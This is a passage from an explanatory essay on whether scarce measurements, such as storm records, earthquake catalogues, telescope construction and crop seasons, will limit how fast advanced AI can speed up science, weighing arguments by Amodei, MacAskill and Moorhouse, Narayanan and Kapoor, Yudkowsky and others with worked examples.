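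Other samples grow if researchers wait. The 20 storms in the FourCastNet test came from six years, so another 20 would take about six more. Large earthquakes on a single fault can take centuries. Waiting helps more with a steady trend, because a longer record contains both more data and a larger total change. If yearly variations are independent and have a typical size σ, the typical error of a trend measured over T years is about

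σ × √12 / T^1.5

With σ = 0.1 °C, the error is 0.11 °C per decade after ten years, 0.04 after twenty and 0.014 after forty. Each doubling of the record cuts the error to about a third. Slow changes in the ocean can last for decades, so real years are not fully independent and the true improvement is smaller.

Researchers can also extend some samples with evidence from elsewhere, but only if the same processes are at work. They can train a model of Atlantic tropical cyclones on Pacific ones, but not on North Atlantic winter storms, which form through different processes.

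### What simulations add

Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 50 times and gets 30 heads. A computer can simulate a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The simulated share of heads will be within about 0.05 percentage points of 60%. But the uncertainty about the real coin is still √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about seven percentage points, because the simulation only assumes that the chance of heads is 60%.

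The same applies to very large weather ensembles. An outcome with a 1% chance in each forecast has only about a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 50 forecasts, but should appear about ten times in a thousand, so the larger ensemble describes the model's rare outcomes much better. If the model wrongly gives a 1% event zero probability, however, the event will not appear even in a million runs.

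Simulations can still reveal unnoticed consequences of an assumption. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, used a weather model to search for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They found changes that turned the simulated storm west towards the United States, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Emergency planners could use such a storm to test their preparations. To estimate how often one might occur, they would also need to know how likely those starting conditions are and whether the model is accurate for storms that strong.

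Physics-based climate models have an advantage here because researchers can test many of the models' assumptions separately. Laboratory measurements show how carbon dioxide and water vapour absorb infrared light, and those results also apply in a warmer world. Clouds are harder to simulate because many form on scales too small for a global model to calculate directly. Modellers approximate them with simpler formulas and adjust some of the numbers to match recent observations, so this part of the simulation still depends on the one climate record they have.

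## Whether measurement will cap AI-driven discovery

There is only one sky to observe, but people could build more telescopes, floats and seismometers. Writers who expect AI to transform science disagree about how much waiting for these instruments would slow that transformation.

### What Amodei and his critics expect

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, considers the years after someone builds an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He assumes it could run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He borrows an idea from economics to estimate what it could do. More intelligence helps little when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He lists five things that could be scarce or fixed: the speed of the outside world, data, the predictability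 of complex systems, what people and laws allow, and what physics allows.

His example of scarce data is particle physics. Physicists have many theories but too few accelerator measurements to choose between them. He is not sure a superintelligence would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

That exception matters to his argument because he expects AI to find ways round many of these limits over time. He means AI that runs the whole research process and invents new ways of measuring, and he complains that people often take him to mean AI that analyses data. He credits more than half of all progress in biology to roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for observing or altering cells. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers, partly because some came so late. Biologists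 had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a natural defence system in bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

Critics in an online discussion of the essay thought he was too cautious because he treats AI as if it would stop improving soon after overtaking the best people. They argued that much more capable machines could put more thought into a single bottleneck than humanity has ever put into any subject, and they doubted that anyone could be confident the machines would find no way around it. One critic also expected human-like robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold. The critics' argument is good for limits that few people have tried hard to remove, such as the small number of firms that make infrared detectors, but much weaker for a planet's twelve-year orbit, which more thought cannot shorten.

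### A century in a decade, or slow change

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that this requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, allowing for discoveries becoming harder to make and researchers duplicating one another's work. They round this up to 1,000-fold, then raise it to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, a thousand times the growth they think necessary.

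MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why experiments would not hold progress back further. Average progress could be rapid even if particle physics and medicine made none. Researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and design the rest much better. Experiments would also become more valuable, so people would pay for more of them.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to change the world gradually even if its capabilities keep advancing quickly. They argue that many of the limits on AI come from organisations, laws and habits, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the mid-20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks of keeping it. Large telescopes fit this argument quite well, since about half the lead time of Webb, Roman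 and Rubin had passed before anyone approved construction.

The tenfold allowance is the weakest step in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation, because it assumes that more thinking can make up for missing measurements. Suppose thinking, E, and measuring, M, both start at 1, and AI then multiplies E by 10,000 while M doubles. If each can partly replace the other, progress might follow √(E × M), which rises 141-fold. If every result needs fixed amounts of both, progress is limited by whichever is smaller, so it doubles. Much of the disagreement is about which formula better describes a given science.

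### How much a falling apple can teach

The best-known argument that thinking can replace measuring is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), by Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. In the story, stars begin to flicker one at a time, sending a message at about one bit a second to an Earth where the average IQ is 140. From a handful of pictures sent ten years apart, people work out much of the physics of the universe the message came from. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

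He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Ten bits could therefore identify one of 1,024 equally likely theories, and twenty bits one of about a million. An uncompressed frame from a basic webcam has more than seven million bits (640 × 480 pixels, with 24 bits each), but a bit is useful only if the theories predict different values for it. If two theories predict exactly the same film, even a perfect reasoner can't use the film to choose between them.

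*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist, makes this objection in detail. Two apples falling side by side attract each other, but extremely weakly. With no other forces acting, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other in ten seconds. (The physicist's figure is about a tenth of this, but the conclusion is the same.) If a webcam pixel covers a millimetre, that is about a millionth of a pixel. A film of the apples therefore seems to be evidence against Newton's theory, since both fall at the same rate and neither visibly moves towards the other.

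A gentle breeze would push the apples billions of times harder than gravity pulls them toward each other. It might also push them slightly together, so averaging many films would not reliably remove its effect. Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in 1798, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms and an enclosure that kept out draughts.

The two writers are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky says the superintelligence would consider general relativity, not that it would know the theory was true. The physicist asks whether it could give the theory a high probability. A mathematician with no data might write down the right equations, but would have no reason to prefer them to many others.

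The history of general relativity gives each side some support. By 1859 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning about a hundredth of a degree per century faster than Newton's theory predicted. The crucial data had been available for 56 years when Einstein explained the difference in 1915, and a better reasoner might have explained it much sooner. But the data came from long and precise observations of Mercury, which a film of a falling apple could not have replaced.

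Even in Yudkowsky's story, new data are very valuable. After ten years of work on the first picture, two main theories still remain. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which arrive in about two minutes, are enough to discredit one of them.

Real sciences also differ in how much more they can learn from existing data. ECMWF's neural network still outperformed the physics-based model when researchers withheld some of the network's observations, so forecasters had not been getting everything they could from the data. But the neural networks in *EarthquakeNPP* did not beat ETAS overall. Given that result, nobody can assume that earthquake catalogues contain a large hidden signal, although there may still be more to learn from them.

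### Could AI and robots build telescopes faster?

Some waits in building a telescope are physically unavoidable, but they are short compared with the lead time. Cooling Rubin's main mirror, testing Webb in the cold and commissioning it after launch took about a year in total, compared with lead times of 16 to 26 years. The true total is higher, because this leaves out polishing mirrors, proving new technology and repairing faults, all of which need repeated physical tests. Even so, most of the time went on things that better design, faster manufacturing and quicker decisions could shorten. The team building Lazuli is already trying to shorten them without advanced AI.

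Robots could help with manufacturing. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to eventually build factories and more robots with little human labour, after which industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. If output doubled every year, it would grow tenfold in a little over three years. They expect this growth to start gradually because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

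They also expect robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them, as solar panels did. Since 1976, the price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, an average price drop of about 27% each time capacity doubled. Floats, small satellites and the telescopes of the Argus Array could become cheaper similarly, because factories can make them by the hundred or thousand. A 39-metre telescope would benefit less. Robots could make its 798 mirror segments more cheaply, but its dome and supporting structure are close to one-offs.

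Greater wealth and automation would not necessarily lead to more telescopes. Governments could already afford several more Extremely Large Telescopes and have chosen not to build them. If robots cut the cost tenfold, a government might build ten telescopes for the same money, or build one and spend the rest on something else. Anyone using robots to build on a mountain or release instruments in a country's waters would still need permission. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest here, because faster manufacturing does not speed up decisions about funding or permits.

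### Choosing what to observe

Choosing experiments carefully can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 explanations is right. Testing them one by one would take about 512 tests on average. If each test could rule out half of the remaining explanations, ten tests would be enough.

Machines have worked on this principle for some time. King describes Adam, a robot scientist his team built to study yeast genes. Adam's software represented competing explanations in logic and selected experiments that would distinguish between them. Laboratory robots ran the experiments, and the software used the results to revise the probability of each explanation. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a far larger effort, in which AI does the equivalent of millions of years of human work to design the most useful experiments.

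A project that needs fewer experiments may not finish sooner if it has to run them one after another. Ten crop tests take one growing season if a researcher can plan them all in advance and run them in ten fields, but ten seasons if the design of each test depends on the result of the last. Amodei gives this dependence as one reason a major project may have a minimum length that more intelligence cannot reduce.

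As an extreme case, Jupiter takes twelve years to orbit the Sun and, seen from a distant star, would take about 30 hours to cross the Sun's face. An astronomer who already knew when a similar planet would next cross its star could book 30 hours on a telescope instead of watching the star for twelve years, but would still have to wait for the crossing.

Choosing observations to settle known questions can also mean missing something unexpected. The geologists who discovered hydrothermal vents in 1977 were looking for hot springs and had no biologist on board, because nobody expected to find so many animals. A planner could set aside some time for exploring, as astronomers do with wide surveys, but that would leave less time for the known questions.

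### When measuring speeds up too

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) uses Amdahl's law to estimate how much AI could speed up different fields. If AI can help with about 30% of the work in commercial aviation, even a perfect AI would make progress there only about 1.4 times as fast. He adds that if AI also removed some of the physical bottlenecks, the proportions could change and the speed-up would be larger.

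A ten-year project with eight years of measuring and two of analysis shows the size of the difference. The last two columns are for the case where AI makes the analysis a hundred times faster.

| Speed of measuring | Total, with analysis as now | Total, with faster analysis | Total, with faster analysis and a 15-year wait for the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 years | 8.02 years | 23.02 years |
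| Twofold | 6 years | 4.02 years | 19.02 years |
| Tenfold | 2.8 years | 0.82 years | 15.82 years |

Without the wait for an instrument, the overall speed-up rises from 1.25 times to about 2.5 times if measuring also becomes twice as fast, and to about 12 times if it becomes ten times as fast. Better instruments make fast analysis more valuable because it saves just under two years in every case, which is 20% of a ten-year project but 71% of a 2.8-year one.

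If researchers must first build the instrument, the original total is 25 years, and measuring ten times faster reduces it only to 15.82 years. If AI and robots also made construction ten times faster, the total would fall to 2.32 years. If construction and measuring were both twice as fast, it would be 11.52 years.

These totals assume that all of the measuring can go faster. Ten identical telescopes could survey a given number of galaxies in a tenth of the time, but planting ten times as many wheat plots does not make the wheat ripen sooner. If three of the eight years of measuring are growing seasons and the other five speed up tenfold, the project takes 3.52 years, or 2.8 times as fast as before. More machinery could save at most about another half a year.

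### What AI's own progress depends on

A shortage of telescopes can delay a discovery about galaxies without delaying progress in AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse trace improvements in AI to more computing power and better algorithms. They also describe a *software feedback loop*, in which AI systems find ways to improve AI, and the improved systems then find more. This could continue for a while without more chips or power stations. They estimate a roughly even chance that the loop would accelerate AI progress. Researchers working on AI still have to run experiments on models, but they typically wait days for a result instead of years.

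Power supply, chip production, hardware speed and a shortage of training data could all limit how far companies can scale up AI. Measurements of distant galaxies are not among these limits, so evidence about slow telescopes is of very little use in predicting how capable AI will become.

AI may still face a measurement limit of another kind. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Arvind Narayanan argues that AI has to learn many practical tasks by doing them in real organisations. Developers must wait for the AI to make mistakes it can learn from, and people may not want it to practise on them. Cotra asks whether skills learned from games, computer code and simulations could carry over instead. Narayanan agrees that this would count against his view, as would truly convincing simulations of the real tasks. Their disagreement is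 about data on human activities, so better scientific instruments would not help settle it.

Cotra mainly worries that companies might use AI almost entirely to develop better AI, so that most of its effects on the outside world come late and suddenly. If so, AI could improve very quickly for several years while astronomy and oceanography hardly speed up. Slow progress in those fields would therefore not show that AI had stopped improving.

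Specialised scientific models, by contrast, often learn directly from measurements. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can predict in seconds a structure that once took a whole PhD to determine, but Duraisamy estimates that producing its training data took about 100,000 years of PhD-level work. AI weather models also depend on past measurements.

Even far more capable AI will not make harvests or large earthquakes come sooner, so discoveries that depend on them will still be limited by how often they occur. The case for a slowdown in science as a whole is weaker, and depends on how much the fields rely on one another.

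Suppose nine of ten equally important fields speed up tenfold, while the tenth does not speed up. If the fields are independent, average progress is 9.1 times faster than before, in line with MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument about averages. But if an invention used to need a year of work from each field in turn, it now takes 1.9 years instead of ten, a speedup of 5.3 times. The slow field accounts for more than half of those 1.9 years.

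Most research in mathematics, computer science and cell biology can go ahead without new measurements of galaxies. Astronomy sometimes matters to engineers, but often much later. GPS relies on corrections from Einstein's theories, without which the satellites' clocks would gain about 38 microseconds a day. The first GPS satellite launched in 1978, nearly sixty years after astronomers found early support for general relativity by measuring starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse. Earth observation and crop trials have more immediate uses. Even if AI greatly speeds up the rest of science, farmers will still need varieties that researchers have tested in real fields.

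### Understanding as well as speed

Astronomers want more than faster results. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao give the example of how galaxies change over time. Astronomers already know the main forces involved, and their simulations closely reproduce what telescopes see. They still want to know which features matter, how a galaxy came to look the way it does, and how to explain this so that others understand it. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao think this helps explain why programs that "rediscover" Newton's laws from data have made little impression on working astronomers.

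If people need to understand a result, the time they spend learning adds to the length of the project. Suppose astronomers need six months to understand the results of the fastest version of the ten-year project. The total rises from 0.82 years to 1.32, and the speed-up falls from about 12 times to 7.6 times. AI could shorten those six months by explaining its results well. But according to the article, astronomers may also drift towards the questions AI makes easy, and may become worse at devising new kinds of observation if they leave that work to machines.

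Understanding matters less when people mainly want a result they can use. A family leaving home before a flood needs an accurate forecast, whether or not anyone fully understands how the neural network produced it. Astronomers may also come to accept new kinds of understanding, as they did with computer simulations. Twenty years ago, some of them dismissed simulations as not real theory, but simulations are now an ordinary part of the field, though astronomers still check them against observations.
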